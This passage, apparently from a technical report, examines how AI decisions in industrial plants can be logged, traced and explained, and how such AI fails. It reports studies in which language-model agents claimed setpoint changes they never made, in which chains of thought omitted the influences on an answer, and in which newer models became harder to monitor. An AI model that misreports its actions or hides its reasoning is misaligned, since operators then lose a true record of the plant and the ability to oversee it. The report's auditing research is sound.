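If a vendor runs the forecast model and the optimiser in its own data centre, the plant may receive only the final setpoint. The vendor then holds the inputs, the model version and the forecast. An investigator can examine the PLC on site but has to ask the vendor for the rest, and the vendor may itself be under suspicion.

The two companies may also keep records for different periods. If the works stores its historian data for five years and the vendor deletes its request logs after 30 days, investigators who start six weeks after a decision will find only the works' records. Logs can also be lost when the works changes vendor, unless the contract covers the old records. Clocks, tank names and units may differ too, so someone has to convert one company's records to match the other's.

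The way AI connects to a control system can also make decisions harder to trace. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*, a 2026 review of control architectures, notes that engineers who integrate AI into control logic do so through vendor-specific interfaces. A plant with three AI products may therefore have logs in three incompatible formats. CISA advises operators to find out where vendors host their models and to write audit capabilities into cloud contracts. It also warns that a lack of vendor transparency could hide functions that make outside connections or alter normal engineering work.

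### Controllers react to one another

In the example so far, each step affects only the next, from the sensors to the blower. Real controllers also respond to the effects of each other's actions. Suppose the same blower supplies a second tank with its own oxygen controller and air valve.

When the first tank's setpoint falls to 1.7, the blower slows and the second tank gets less air. The second controller opens its valve to compensate. This takes air from the first tank, where the oxygen falls to 1.5, so the PLC raises the blower speed from 52.5% to 55%. Both controllers followed their rules, and their logs may be complete. But someone who reads only the second tank's log will see that the valve opened because the oxygen was low, and won't see the ammonium forecast that started the sequence.

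The investigator has to line up the two logs to within a few seconds and know that the tanks share a blower, which the piping diagram shows if it is up to date. As controllers are added, the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of logs. Two controllers make one pair, five make ten pairs and ten make 45. In most pairs, the controllers will have little effect on each other, but the investigator may not know which pairs to ignore.

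AI can also make the sequence circular. The forecast model takes in recent oxygen and ammonium readings, which depend partly on the setpoints the optimiser chose earlier in the night. An error at 01:00 can therefore reach the 03:00 forecast through the water, without any message between the programs. CISA warns that tighter coupling between actions raises the risk of cascading failure.

### Agents delegate to other agents

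An AI agent can divide a task into parts and give them to other agents, so the chain of decisions may differ from one run to the next. In May 2026, Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published guidance on these systems, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It mainly covers agents built on language models in IT environments, but it is also meant for operators of critical infrastructure. Its section on accountability describes three difficulties that directly affect tracing.

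One reason is hidden delegation, in which agents may start secondary tasks, create further agents or form long chains of delegation that operators can't always see. Suppose the works replaces its optimiser with a coordinating agent. The agent asks a data agent to check the ammonium load, a planning agent to choose a setpoint and an execution agent to send it. The data agent finds that the ammonium sensor has failed, uses yesterday's average instead and reports that the load is normal. The planning agent's log then shows a sensible decision based on a normal load. The substitution appears only in the data agent's log, and an investigator who doesn't know this agent took part has no reason to look there.

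Poor reproducibility also makes decisions harder to trace. An agent can respond to the same prompt with different actions, for the reasons already described for language models. When several agents are involved, an early difference can also change which agents take part later, so a rerun may not include the step the investigator wants to examine.

The guidance also warns that logs may be fragmented among agents that each handled a small part of the task. The logs may also be very large, because they include long reasoning chains and a lot of background data, much of which can be repetitive or irrelevant. Some of the agent's tools may operate outside the monitored system. In one scenario, an intruder acts through a trusted agent's identity, so the log entries look normal, which delays detection. The guidance bases these warnings on reasoning and hypothetical cases, and gives no figures for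 how often such problems occur.

Experiments on failed agent runs provide some quantitative evidence. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines failure attribution as using the transcript of a failed run to find the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the failure. Step accuracy measures how often a method names the exact step. Agent accuracy measures how often it names the right agent, which is a coarser test because one agent may take many steps.

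*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was markedly less accurate at identifying the faulty step than the faulty agent. The paper notes that longer logs typically make the task more ambiguous, because the decisive error lies further from the visible failure. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) adds that redundant and noisy logs interfere with language models that search for the cause. At the works, this would correspond to knowing that the data agent was at fault but not which of its 40 actions to correct.

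The experiments used general agent tasks. Decisions in plant control may be easier to trace in some respects, since physical measurements can rule out some explanations. But the tested methods received the transcript of the run, while a plant investigator may have to assemble one from several companies. The task definition also assumes a single decisive mistake. In the 03:10 example, the low forecast and the relaxed limit both contributed, so naming only one step would be incomplete.

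Somebody has to be responsible for joining the records. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for one recoverable chain that connects the request, the data, the tool calls, any human approval and the final action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for keeping the trail coherent across agents and organisations to the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. If each vendor supplies its own coordinating agent, the plant may first have to decide who that operator is.

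### A success message does not prove that anything changed

A trace can be complete up to the last command and still mislead. Suppose an operator had switched the blower to manual at 60% at 02:55 to deal with a noisy bearing. At 03:10, the PLC would still accept the new setpoint and return a success message. The investigator could then trace the number 1.7 back to the weather forecast, even though the blower never slowed and the setpoint change had nothing to do with the breach.

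*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about this gap between a tool's response and its actual effect. It examines agents that use engineering software to change designs, run simulations and submit the results for official use. Its main example is a cold plate, a part with internal channels that carry liquid to cool a battery.

The existing design has eight channels, each 1.5 mm wide. At the normal coolant flow, the new design must keep the maximum temperature at or below 40°C and the pressure drop at or below 45 kilopascals. The agent proposes twelve channels, each 1.6 mm wide. A simplified calculation gives 39.44°C and 40.44 kilopascals, so the proposal meets both limits. But the design program might save the new file and report success while the channels are still 1.5 mm wide. A later simulation might also use the old geometry, run without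 errors and produce a well-formed report about the wrong design. To catch either fault, someone has to measure the saved design and check which version the simulation used.

Wang and colleagues tested four sets of controls on 29 hazardous cases that they had prepared in advance. They counted how often each set let a hazardous change into the official design:

| Controls | Hazardous changes accepted |
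|---|---|
| Trust the tool's success message and the report's label | 29 of 29 |
| Also check versions and prevent conflicting or duplicate writes | 26 of 29 |
| Also isolate the proposed design and recheck versions before acceptance | 22 of 29 |
| Also apply engineering rules, including checks of actual effects | 0 of 29 |

In the last result, 0 out of 29, the system blocked 22 changes as confirmed violations, held four because required facts were missing and sent back three because the official design had changed. The rules and the test cases shared the same assumptions, so the result shows that the software followed its specification on known cases. Wang and colleagues state that it is neither a detection rate for unseen faults nor a probability of safety.

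A later test supports their caution. The requirements specified a channel width of 1.6 mm, but the researchers gave the software a design with 2.4 mm channels. The software checked the number of channels, the wall thickness and the number of mounting holes, but nobody had included a check of the channel width, so it accepted the design. It rejected the design after the researchers added that check.

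In another batch of tests, an audit went wrong even though the relevant fact was on record. A language model using real design tools produced 49 accepted changes, and a separate audit script passed 48 of them. Eighteen of the 49 concerned a mounting bracket, and for all 18 the design tool had recorded that the bracket's mounting interface was not preserved. The software that relayed the tool's results to the checks had replaced this warning with a fixed "match", and the audit script passed 17 of the 18. The script also misread the distance the model had moved the holes as their distance from the edge. In one case, the centre of a hole lay at 120.5 mm on a plate about 120 mm long.

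These tests used engineering software and simulated approval systems, not live plant control, and Wang and colleagues do not offer their framework as a replacement for functional-safety certification. Unlike a design office, a plant has sensors that can often show within minutes whether an action had its intended effect. For the setpoint change, the investigator would compare the command with the PLC's mode, the measured blower speed and the oxygen readings that followed.

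### How gaps multiply

The problems described above may each be uncommon. Suppose that for 95% of decisions, the works has a complete record from any given layer that the investigator can match to the records around it. If gaps in the five layers occur independently, the share of decisions with a full trace is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

About 23% of decisions therefore have a gap somewhere in their record, although each layer looks well documented on its own. With ten layers, the share of decisions with a full trace falls to 60%. To fully trace 95% of decisions across five layers, the works would need a complete, matching record from each layer about 99% of the time.

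An incomplete trace can still be useful. In this calculation, about 90% of the incomplete traces lack only one layer's record. If the forecast model's log is missing but the optimiser's log includes the forecast it received, the investigator can recover the number 40, though possibly not the reason for it.

The assumption that gaps occur independently is doubtful, because layers often share a clock, a network or a log server. Suppose the only cause of gaps is a shared log server that is down 5% of the time. Each of the five layers still has a record for 95% of decisions, but the gaps coincide, so the share of decisions with a full trace rises from 77% to 95%. The other 5% of decisions have no records in any layer. With independent gaps, all five records would be missing for only about one decision in three million.

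Wang and colleagues observed a similar pattern when they withheld facts that their software needed to approve a design. When four required facts each had an independent 20% chance of being unavailable, the software put 55.5% of acceptable designs on hold, close to the 59% that the same kind of calculation predicts (1 − 0.8⁴). When a shared service failed and removed several facts together, it put 22% or 17% on hold, depending on the service. They caution that the lower figures don't make shared failures safer.

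Gaps in the records can also coincide with the events that people most want to investigate. A power failure may stop the pumps and the log server together, and a flood of alarms may overload the system that stores them. Suppose disturbances take up 2% of the time, and each layer has a complete record for 96% of decisions in normal operation but only 50% during a disturbance. Suppose also that the layers' gaps are independent within each period. Each layer still averages about 95%, and a full trace exists for about 80% of all decisions, slightly more than in the original calculation, but for only 3% of those made during disturbances.

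## Can logs and explanations make AI decisions auditable?

Better logs can fill many of the gaps in a trace, but even a complete log may not explain a decision. In the 03:10 example, an auditor may want a record of the setpoint change, a way to reproduce it, or a reason for it. The log provides the record, and the auditor can reproduce the forecast of 40 kg per hour from the stored inputs and the archived model. Neither the record nor the reproduced forecast shows why the model predicted 40 when 55 arrived. Engineers use explanation methods to investigate this, but these methods are much less reliable than a good log.

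### What a log entry should contain

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to log the inputs and outputs of their AI components, with timestamps. An auditor needs more than that for a closed-loop system. The entry below would have been enough to audit the invented setpoint change.

| Field | Example | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronised time | Forecast at 03:00:00, command at 03:10:04, clock within 10 milliseconds of the site reference | The order of events across systems |
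| Inputs and data quality | Oxygen 1.6, valid; ammonium reading valid, sensor calibrated 12 days earlier; weather forecast issued at midnight | Whether the model received sound data |
| Model and configuration version | Forecast model 4.2, data-preparation code 1.9, optimiser settings 17 | What to load in order to repeat the decision |
| Output | Forecast 40 kg per hour, setpoint 1.7 | What the AI requested |
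| Limits applied | Ammonium at most 4.0 mg per litre; setpoint between 1.5 and 2.5; request not altered | Whether a limit shaped or changed the command |
| Approver | Manager's standing authorisation for night operation; engineer's approval of the 4.0 limit | On whose authority the AI acted |
| Resulting plant state | PLC in automatic mode, blower at 52.5% at 03:10:06 | Whether the command took effect |

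The data-quality flag matters because without it, a substituted reading looks like any other number in the log. The logging software can only record the plant state later, so it has to use a second entry with the same identifier.

For advisory AI, the log should also record what the operator saw and whether they accepted the advice. Rejected advice is worth keeping. For example, if operators rejected a model's recommendations on most nights in March, that is relevant to the decision to approve it for closed-loop use in April.

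### Who writes the log

CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise plants to give the AI an identity in the logs that is distinct from ordinary machine and user accounts. The optimiser should therefore not share an account with maintenance staff. An agent that works through an operator's login causes a worse problem, because the log then records its commands as the operator's, who may not have been on site. Where several agents work together, each needs its own identity.

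The AI should not be able to write to its own log. Otherwise a software fault, or an intruder who has taken over the AI, could change the evidence along with the process. A plant can avoid this by placing a separate recorder on the connection between the optimiser and the SCADA server. The recorder copies every request and reply to a log server that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Each entry can also include a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that an entry altered later no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next.

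Such protection also preserves false statements. If the optimiser reports that the ammonium sensor was working when it had failed, the log will keep that report intact. The recorder should therefore take readings and fault flags directly from the control system. It should also keep its entries locally until the log server confirms receipt, in case a disturbance in the plant also takes down the server.

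### Parts lists and replay

A version number helps only if someone can find out what that version contained. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a software product, and CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to ask vendors for one. An AI bill of materials also lists items such as the base model, the training data and the data-preparation code.

Suppose the vendor discovers in June that version 1.9 of the data-preparation code mishandles missing ammonium readings. If the works has a bill of materials for each release and a version number in each log entry, it can list every night the faulty code set the oxygen target. Otherwise, it has to ask the vendor which customers and dates were affected.

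*Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a short concept note for planned NIST guidance, gives the example of a diagnostic assistant that uses AI bills of materials to provide "traceable, auditable rationales" for its recommendations. A bill of materials lists a system's components, so it can make a recommendation traceable to a version of the system, but it can't explain why the system made that recommendation.

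An auditor who has the listed version and the logged inputs can replay a decision, much as with a PLC program. A plant could replay a small random sample every week, which would expose missing fields before an investigation needed them. For a language model, the log must also include the full text of the request, the settings that control randomness and the original answer. Even then, a model in a vendor's data centre may answer differently when the request is replayed, and once the vendor retires that model, the auditor can no longer replay the decision and has only the logged answer to examine.

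### Storage and vendor access

Storage costs depend mostly on how often the AI acts and how much data it reads. If an entry like the one above takes 20 kilobytes, a plant where the AI makes one decision an hour will log about 175 megabytes a year, which costs almost nothing to keep. A controller that read 363 sensors, as one at Kawasaki does, and acted every second would need about 183 gigabytes a year for its inputs alone, at 16 bytes per reading. Archived models can take more space than the logs. One copy of a language model with 685 billion parameters takes about 685 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

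A log that points to the historian instead of copying the model's inputs saves space, but it can make a replay inaccurate. Many historians store a new reading only when it differs from the last stored one by more than a set amount. If that amount is 0.1 and the oxygen reading rises from 1.60 to 1.68, the historian still holds 1.60, although the model received 1.68.

When a vendor runs the model, access depends on the contract. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest that plants ask whether the product can run on site, set terms for how the vendor uses their data, and keep control over switching AI features off. They also say the vendor should disclose any sign that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This disclosure would especially help auditors, because they can't tell from one plant's log that the same model has already failed at another.

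### How feature attribution works

Feature attribution is the most common way to try to explain a learned model's output. It scores each input by how much it contributed to that output. Researchers have tested it in industry mainly on anomaly detectors, which learn a plant's normal behaviour and raise an alarm when readings depart from it.

Suppose a detector gives the current readings an anomaly score of 10. An engineer replaces the tank level with a normal value, and the score drops to 4. Replacing only the pump status lowers it to 9. The tank level therefore contributed 6 points and the pump status 1. Attribution methods differ in how they choose the replacements and combine the results. SHAP, one of the best known, averages each input's effect over many combinations of inputs. Saliency maps instead use the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to each input.

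Plant data make the replacement step difficult. If the engineer changes the level and leaves the flows alone, the model may receive a combination that can't occur, such as a steady level in a tank that water enters but doesn't leave. The model never learned to score such a state. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) makes a related argument, that SHAP and two similar methods concentrate on individual inputs and miss the interactions between sensors and actuators.

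A correct attribution can also mislead an investigator, because it shows which inputs influenced the model's output rather than what went wrong in the plant. If a faulty valve makes a tank overflow and the detector reacts to the high level, the attribution will correctly identify the level sensor, but the engineer needs to repair the valve.

In Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, Subhash Lakshminarayana of the University of Warwick says explainable AI can be a key tool for decisions in grid control rooms. The article describes a University of Bristol project that added explanation methods to two detectors. Together, the detectors caught all but one of 41 attacks on a water treatment testbed, but the article does not report how often the explanations named the right component. CISA and ASD's ACSC encourage operators to explore such tools, but note that they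 are meant to help AI developers understand their models. The agencies call the tools' adequacy for OT "an open question".

### Tests on industrial data

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, checked the explanations against attacks whose location was known. They used data from two water testbeds in Singapore (SWaT for treatment and WADI for distribution) and a simulated chemical plant. The data contained 156 manipulations of single sensors or actuators.

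The simplest method ranks components by how far each reading differs from the detector's prediction. With the best detector, it ranked the manipulated component first in 40 of the 103 cases the detector had caught (39%) and in the top ten in 68%. The first-place rate was 30% and 24% with two other neural networks, and 18% and 8% with two simpler statistical detectors. Earlier work had reported about 80% within the top few components, but on only ten attacks. Fung and colleagues found that more elaborate attribution methods did worse than this simple ranking when applied at the moment of the alarm.

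Timing explains much of the difficulty. In one attack on a chemical sensor, the detector raised the alarm more than 100 seconds after the manipulation began. By then, other parts of the plant had reacted and looked abnormal too. An alarm in the first few seconds is also a problem, because most of the data still come from normal operation. When the researchers gave the methods a 50-reading window that began exactly when the attack did, one method, LEMNA, improved considerably. With the best detector, it placed the manipulated component an average of 11% of the way down the list, compared with 25% before.

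Operators can't know when an attack began while it is still under way, but an auditor can often establish this afterwards from historian data, and Fung and colleagues recommend using attribution in this way. They also found that a weighted combination of methods worked better than any single method, and that small manipulations and changes to on/off equipment were the hardest to locate.

Newer methods do better. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of impossible combinations. To measure one sensor's contribution to the anomaly score, the method finds three normal periods in which the rest of the plant looked most like it does now, and substitutes that sensor's readings from those periods. If the score is 10 and falls to 4, 5 and 3 with the substituted readings, the average is 4 and the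 sensor's contribution is 6. The table gives results on SWaT, which has 51 sensors and actuators. The first row, calculated for this report, shows what a random ranking would achieve.

| Method | Manipulated components in the top 3 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 6% | 20% |
| KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| ShaTS, a version for time series | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Best variant by Mishra and colleagues | 53.7% | 69.4% |

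On this test, a standard method did no better than chance. The best method left about 31% of the manipulated components out of its top ten, although the detectors caught more than 90% of the anomalous data. Mishra and colleagues also applied their method to an operating blast furnace with the engineering company Paul Wurth. They report that it consistently found the true causes but give no success rate.

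Fung and colleagues asked seven practitioners how useful a list of ten components would be if it sometimes omitted the true one. They rated the list 4.3 out of 5 if it did so 5% of the time, 2.9 at 20%, and 1.6 at 40%. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a list with a 31% omission rate would help only a little.

Identifying the type of cause is also difficult. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) tested attribution software in a simulated oilfield. When the alarm sounded, the software labelled 58% of attacks as equipment faults or environmental effects. Six hours later, it identified 73% of attacks correctly. Under the study's cost assumptions, acting on the most likely label cost about twice as much as escalating every alarm to a person.

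An attribution also applies only to the version of the model that produced it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, trained models to predict the remaining life of aircraft engines from simulated data. Adding 5% noise to the readings hardly changed the ranking of important inputs (correlation 0.98). But when they retrained the same kind of model from a different random starting point, the correlation between the two models' rankings was only 0.63 for one attribution method and 0.56 for another. An auditor who uses this month's retrained model to explain last month's decision may therefore get a different reason, even if both models are equally accurate.

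Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing a deletion test with any such ranking. They erased the 20% of data points that each method had ranked highest. This changed the predicted life by about 35 operating cycles for two methods, but by only 13 for a third, which uses a model's internal attention weights. The third method's ranking had been just as steady under noise as the others.

All these studies concern detectors and predictive models. Attributions for a controller's decisions are even harder to verify, because researchers usually don't know the true reasons for those decisions.

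### Can an auditor trust a language model's stated reasons?

Many language models produce a chain of thought, which is text that works through a problem before the answer, and any of them can generate an explanation of an answer on request. The model generates both kinds of text in the same way as its other output, so they can omit the factors that determined the decision, even though they read like a first-hand account of it.

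Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. If the model then switches to B, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 40% to 90%, and training method and model family predicted them better than size did. Three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart, so the exact figures depend on the scoring method.

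Young also searched for keywords that acknowledged the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Part of the gap may be because final answers tend to be shorter. A plant that stores only the final answers would still lose much of this evidence.

Stated reasons still carry information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

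gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer correctly predicts 80% of a model's answers without the explanation and 84% with it, the error rate falls from 20% to 16%, which is a gain of 20%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics, the gain was between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. However, 5–15% of explanations misled all five AI models acting as observers into making the wrong prediction.

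An auditor can use the same idea at the invented works, where a language model read the shift notes and left the optimiser's safety margin unchanged. Suppose the model's stated reason was that the dairy's discharge was uncertain. The auditor could edit the note to say the discharge is confirmed, then run the model on it many times. If the margin still doesn't change, the stated reason probably wasn't the real one.

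The auditor has to repeat the runs because one answer proves little. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations, partly because they treat single runs as definitive. It adds that asking for an explanation can change the decision. The auditor should therefore use the original instructions word for word.

Other studies show that a model's answer can be independent of much of its stated reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) examined the reasoning steps of 16 leading models on tasks that included mathematics and judging the sentiment of text. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. For one reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 54% on mathematics, so the share of necessary steps depends heavily on the model and the task.

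A mismatch between a model's explanation and its action can be obvious in a control task. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes cases in which a language model controlling a heating system correctly explained that the temperature was at its setpoint and no action was needed, then turned on the fan. A plant could catch this contradiction automatically by comparing the explanation with the command. An explanation that fits the command but omits what actually influenced it is much harder to catch.

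Some designs use a second language model to explain a controller's actions. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), the model receives instructions to explain why an energy-grid agent chose its action, focusing on practical implications rather than the mathematics. The paper warns that this wording assumes the action was right and discourages the model from checking the numbers. The paper suggests asking instead whether the action was consistent with the observed state, but it did not test that version.

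Explanations are easier to check when the model has to quote its evidence. In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026), a language model classified control-system data and copied out the items that supported its decision. When the researchers kept only those items, the decision stayed the same in 95.64% of cases. So the quoted evidence was usually enough to produce the same decision, but this test alone can't show that the model had ignored everything else.

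Newer models may be harder to audit through their reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is much harder to monitor through its chain of thought than the company's earlier models. GPT-6 Astra can also complete many more tasks without any written reasoning. Google DeepMind has said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, though its reasoning remains legible.

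Davies and Bearman propose five measures for developers to report, including how faithful a model's reasoning is and how much access outsiders have to it. None of the three leading US developers reports all five. Developers have a commercial reason to withhold the raw reasoning, because competitors could train their own models on it. A plant that plans to rely on reading a model's reasoning could therefore never be able to do so, or could lose that ability with an upgrade.

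### Models that people can read

A plant can avoid some of these problems by choosing a model simple enough to read. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, and an engineer can inspect the weights. In the energy control-system test, it was right 99.65% of the time and the language model 98.22%, so it made about a fifth as many errors. Neither missed a critical case. The test used only one dataset, which was easy for every method, so simple models may not always suffice. Still, the result shows that a plant should try one before buying a model that needs a separate explanation.

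Other researchers recover readable rules from plant data. *SRLR* (2025) reconstructs the relationships between sensors and actuators using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. On SWaT, for example, it found a link between an inlet valve and a flow sensor. When plant data violate a rule, the alarm can show which one. The paper reports far fewer missed attacks than with deep-learning detectors. An auditor could also compare the recovered rules with the PLC program on file, since a difference might reveal an undocumented change.

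*System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) uses a language model to infer the rules instead. In its published example, the explanation pointed to the valve that the attackers had compromised, but one example isn't enough to establish a success rate. Researchers at KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems* project restrict their detector to connections that physically exist in the plant. They report that it performs about as well as leading detectors despite having fewer parameters.

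An engineer can check ten readable rules in an afternoon but probably not ten thousand, and even a readable rule may be wrong.

### AI that writes fixed control logic

Engineers can also use AI to write the control program and then leave the AI out of the control loop. In *When control meets large language models*, a survey of the field, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) describe language models that help design controllers and others that support research. They see these models as extending what engineers can do rather than replacing them.

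At the invented works, a language model might propose a rule that sets the PLC's oxygen setpoint to 1.7 at night if the measured ammonium load has stayed below 45 kg per hour for 30 minutes, and to 2.0 otherwise. Once engineers have approved the rule and loaded it, an auditor can replay it like any other PLC logic, even if the language model would not write the same rule tomorrow.

The engineers need to check the program in several ways before it goes into service:

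1. A reviewer reads it and asks what happens in unusual conditions. Here, a failed ammonium sensor that reads zero would make the load look low, so the rule would reduce the air just when nobody knows the true load.
2. The engineers add a condition that restores 2.0 whenever the sensor has a fault flag, and run the program on a simulator with past data, including storms and sensor failures.
3. A model checker, a program that searches the possible states of the logic, tests a stated requirement such as "the setpoint is never below 2.0 while the fault flag is set". It either proves the requirement for the logic as modelled or produces a case that breaks it.
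4. A named person approves the tested version, and the works stores it with the requirements and test results.

Ordinary testing can't replace the third step in a large program, because thirty yes/no inputs have more than a billion combinations. A model checker can often cover them without trying each one separately, but it checks only the requirements that somebody wrote down. If nobody thought of the sensor fault, the faulty rule would pass, just as the design with the wrong channel width passed in Wang and colleagues' tests. A language model can suggest both requirements and code, but both may then contain the same mistake about the process. A process engineer should therefore write or review the requirements independently.

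A success rate for AI-written PLC code means little without a definition of success, because a program may compile and still fail its requirements, or meet every written requirement and still run the plant badly.

Fixed logic is also less flexible. The rule above reacts to the measured load, so it can't adjust before more ammonium arrives, and engineers have to revise it when the process changes. It is uncertain how much these limits would matter in practice, because the Veolia study did not compare the AI with a newly tuned fixed rule.

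## How does AI in a plant fail when nobody is attacking it?

Most of these failures start when a sensor reads wrong, the process changes, an answer arrives late, or someone leaves a requirement out of the AI's goal. The AI then produces a plausible output for a situation that doesn't exist, and the PLC carries it out like any other command. Good logs help an auditor find the cause later, but they don't stop a wrong setpoint from reaching the equipment.

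### Faulty readings

Suppose a reactor should run at 3.0 bar and its pressure sensor starts to read 0.3 bar too low. The controller closes the vent until the sensor shows 3.0, which holds the true pressure at 3.3. An AI model that uses the same sensor can't observe the error directly. At best, it can detect that the pressure reading no longer fits the nearby temperatures and flows.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) included a fault of this kind, a biased pressure sensor, in a simulated plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. In one test, statistical monitoring detected the fault within a minute. The cause was harder to identify because a partly blocked vent has similar early symptoms. Across 20 scenarios with one or more faults, a simple diagnostic program ranked a true fault first in 14, and the language model GPT-5 nano did so in 15. When nobody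 intervened, the biased sensor caused the plant to shut down after about three hours. The shutdown was triggered by a high liquid level at the bottom of the column, some distance from the reactor where the sensor was.

*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes an incident at a Korean research institute's test plant, which supplies very dry air of the kind some factories need. A humidity reading that stayed at 0% triggered a cascade of equipment stops. The plant's conventional automation had acted on a value that was almost certainly false. AI that takes its inputs from the same sensors has the same weakness.

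### Drift and unfamiliar conditions

A model can also become wrong even when its input data are accurate, because the process it models has changed. This is called model drift. Suppose a wastewater plant uses a model to predict its ammonium load from the flow. The water usually carries 40 grams of ammonium per cubic metre, so a flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour brings 40 kg. Then a dairy connects to the sewer and the concentration rises to 50 grams. The same flow now brings 50 kg an hour, but the model still predicts 40. A calibration check would not find the problem because the sensors are accurate, and a version check would not find it because nobody has changed the software.

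A storm causes a different kind of error by pushing the flow beyond the range of the training data. If those data stop at 1,500 cubic metres an hour, a model built from decision trees, a common type, will typically give about the same forecast for 3,000 as for 1,500, because it can only average past examples. A neural network's forecast may continue the trend, flatten out or move in the wrong direction, and it will look as precise as it does at normal flows.

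CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that safety-related edge cases are rarely easy to capture in industrial datasets, so there may be the least data on the cases where an error would matter most. Their guidance discusses drift in general terms, without measurements from plants. AI does not always fail in unusual weather, however, and the Veolia works described earlier handled heavy rain better under AI control than under fixed thresholds.

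### Goals that leave something out

An optimiser can cause harm by meeting a goal that its designers specified incompletely. Suppose they reward an aeration controller for clean effluent and low electricity costs but forget about wear on the blower. The controller may then stop and restart the blower 20 times a day as electricity prices change, which saves money but makes the bearings fail early.

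Vyas and Mercangöz's simulations include two cases in which an agent dealt with one part of the plant at the expense of another. The agent used GPT-5 nano, and nothing checked the likely effects of its commands. In the first, a vent lost capacity, and the agent repeatedly cut production and changed the pressure setpoint. These changes upset the balance between the reactor and the column and drained a drum that collects condensed product. The plant shut down about an hour later than it would have without the agent, but by then the original fault had ended.

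In the second case, the drum itself was leaking. The agent lowered the drum's target level, so the level controller drew out more liquid while the leak continued. The plant shut down about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when no agent intervened.

The same agent was useful overall. The plant shut down in 18 of the 20 scenarios without an agent and in nine with this one. But that overall result is little help to an operator dealing with a leaking drum. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging AI advice in industry, notes that a correct diagnosis does not guarantee that the recommended action is permitted or physically adequate.

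Sometimes the right action is to give up on production. In four scenarios where the column lost its condenser cooling, none of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated kept the plant within its limits. The best response was to call for help or shut down in a controlled way. Designers who reward an AI only for keeping the plant running give it no incentive to do either.

### Invented facts and actions

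Language models can state falsehoods in the same tone as facts. In a plant, these falsehoods include claims about what the AI itself has done.

Joo and Kim let language-model agents change setpoints on the Korean test plant, one permitted setpoint per run. In 12 of 14 runs, the agents brought the humidity or temperature into the target band. But in at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes that they had not made. In one, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, giving values for four that it said it had read back from the plant. Twice it found the setpoint unchanged and attributed the difference to the plant.

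The researchers also checked each factual claim the agents made against the readings and tool results available at the time. With GLM-5.2, a large model with publicly available weights, between 24% and 68% of the claims in a run lacked support. With OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's data in every turn, the share was 4% to 19%. That model was also the main judge of the claims, which could have favoured it, but a second judge gave very similar figures for each run. Software between the agents and the PLC kept its own log of every command, but an operator who relied only on the agents' messages would have had a false history of the plant.

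False facts can also enter when an AI reads documents. GE Vernova, which makes power station equipment, developed an assistant that helps engineers trace the cause of an emergency shutdown through the control logic. In an early prototype, a model that reads images extracted the logic from a 6,979-page printout. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) reports that only about half of the connections the model extracted were correct, even by a lenient measure.

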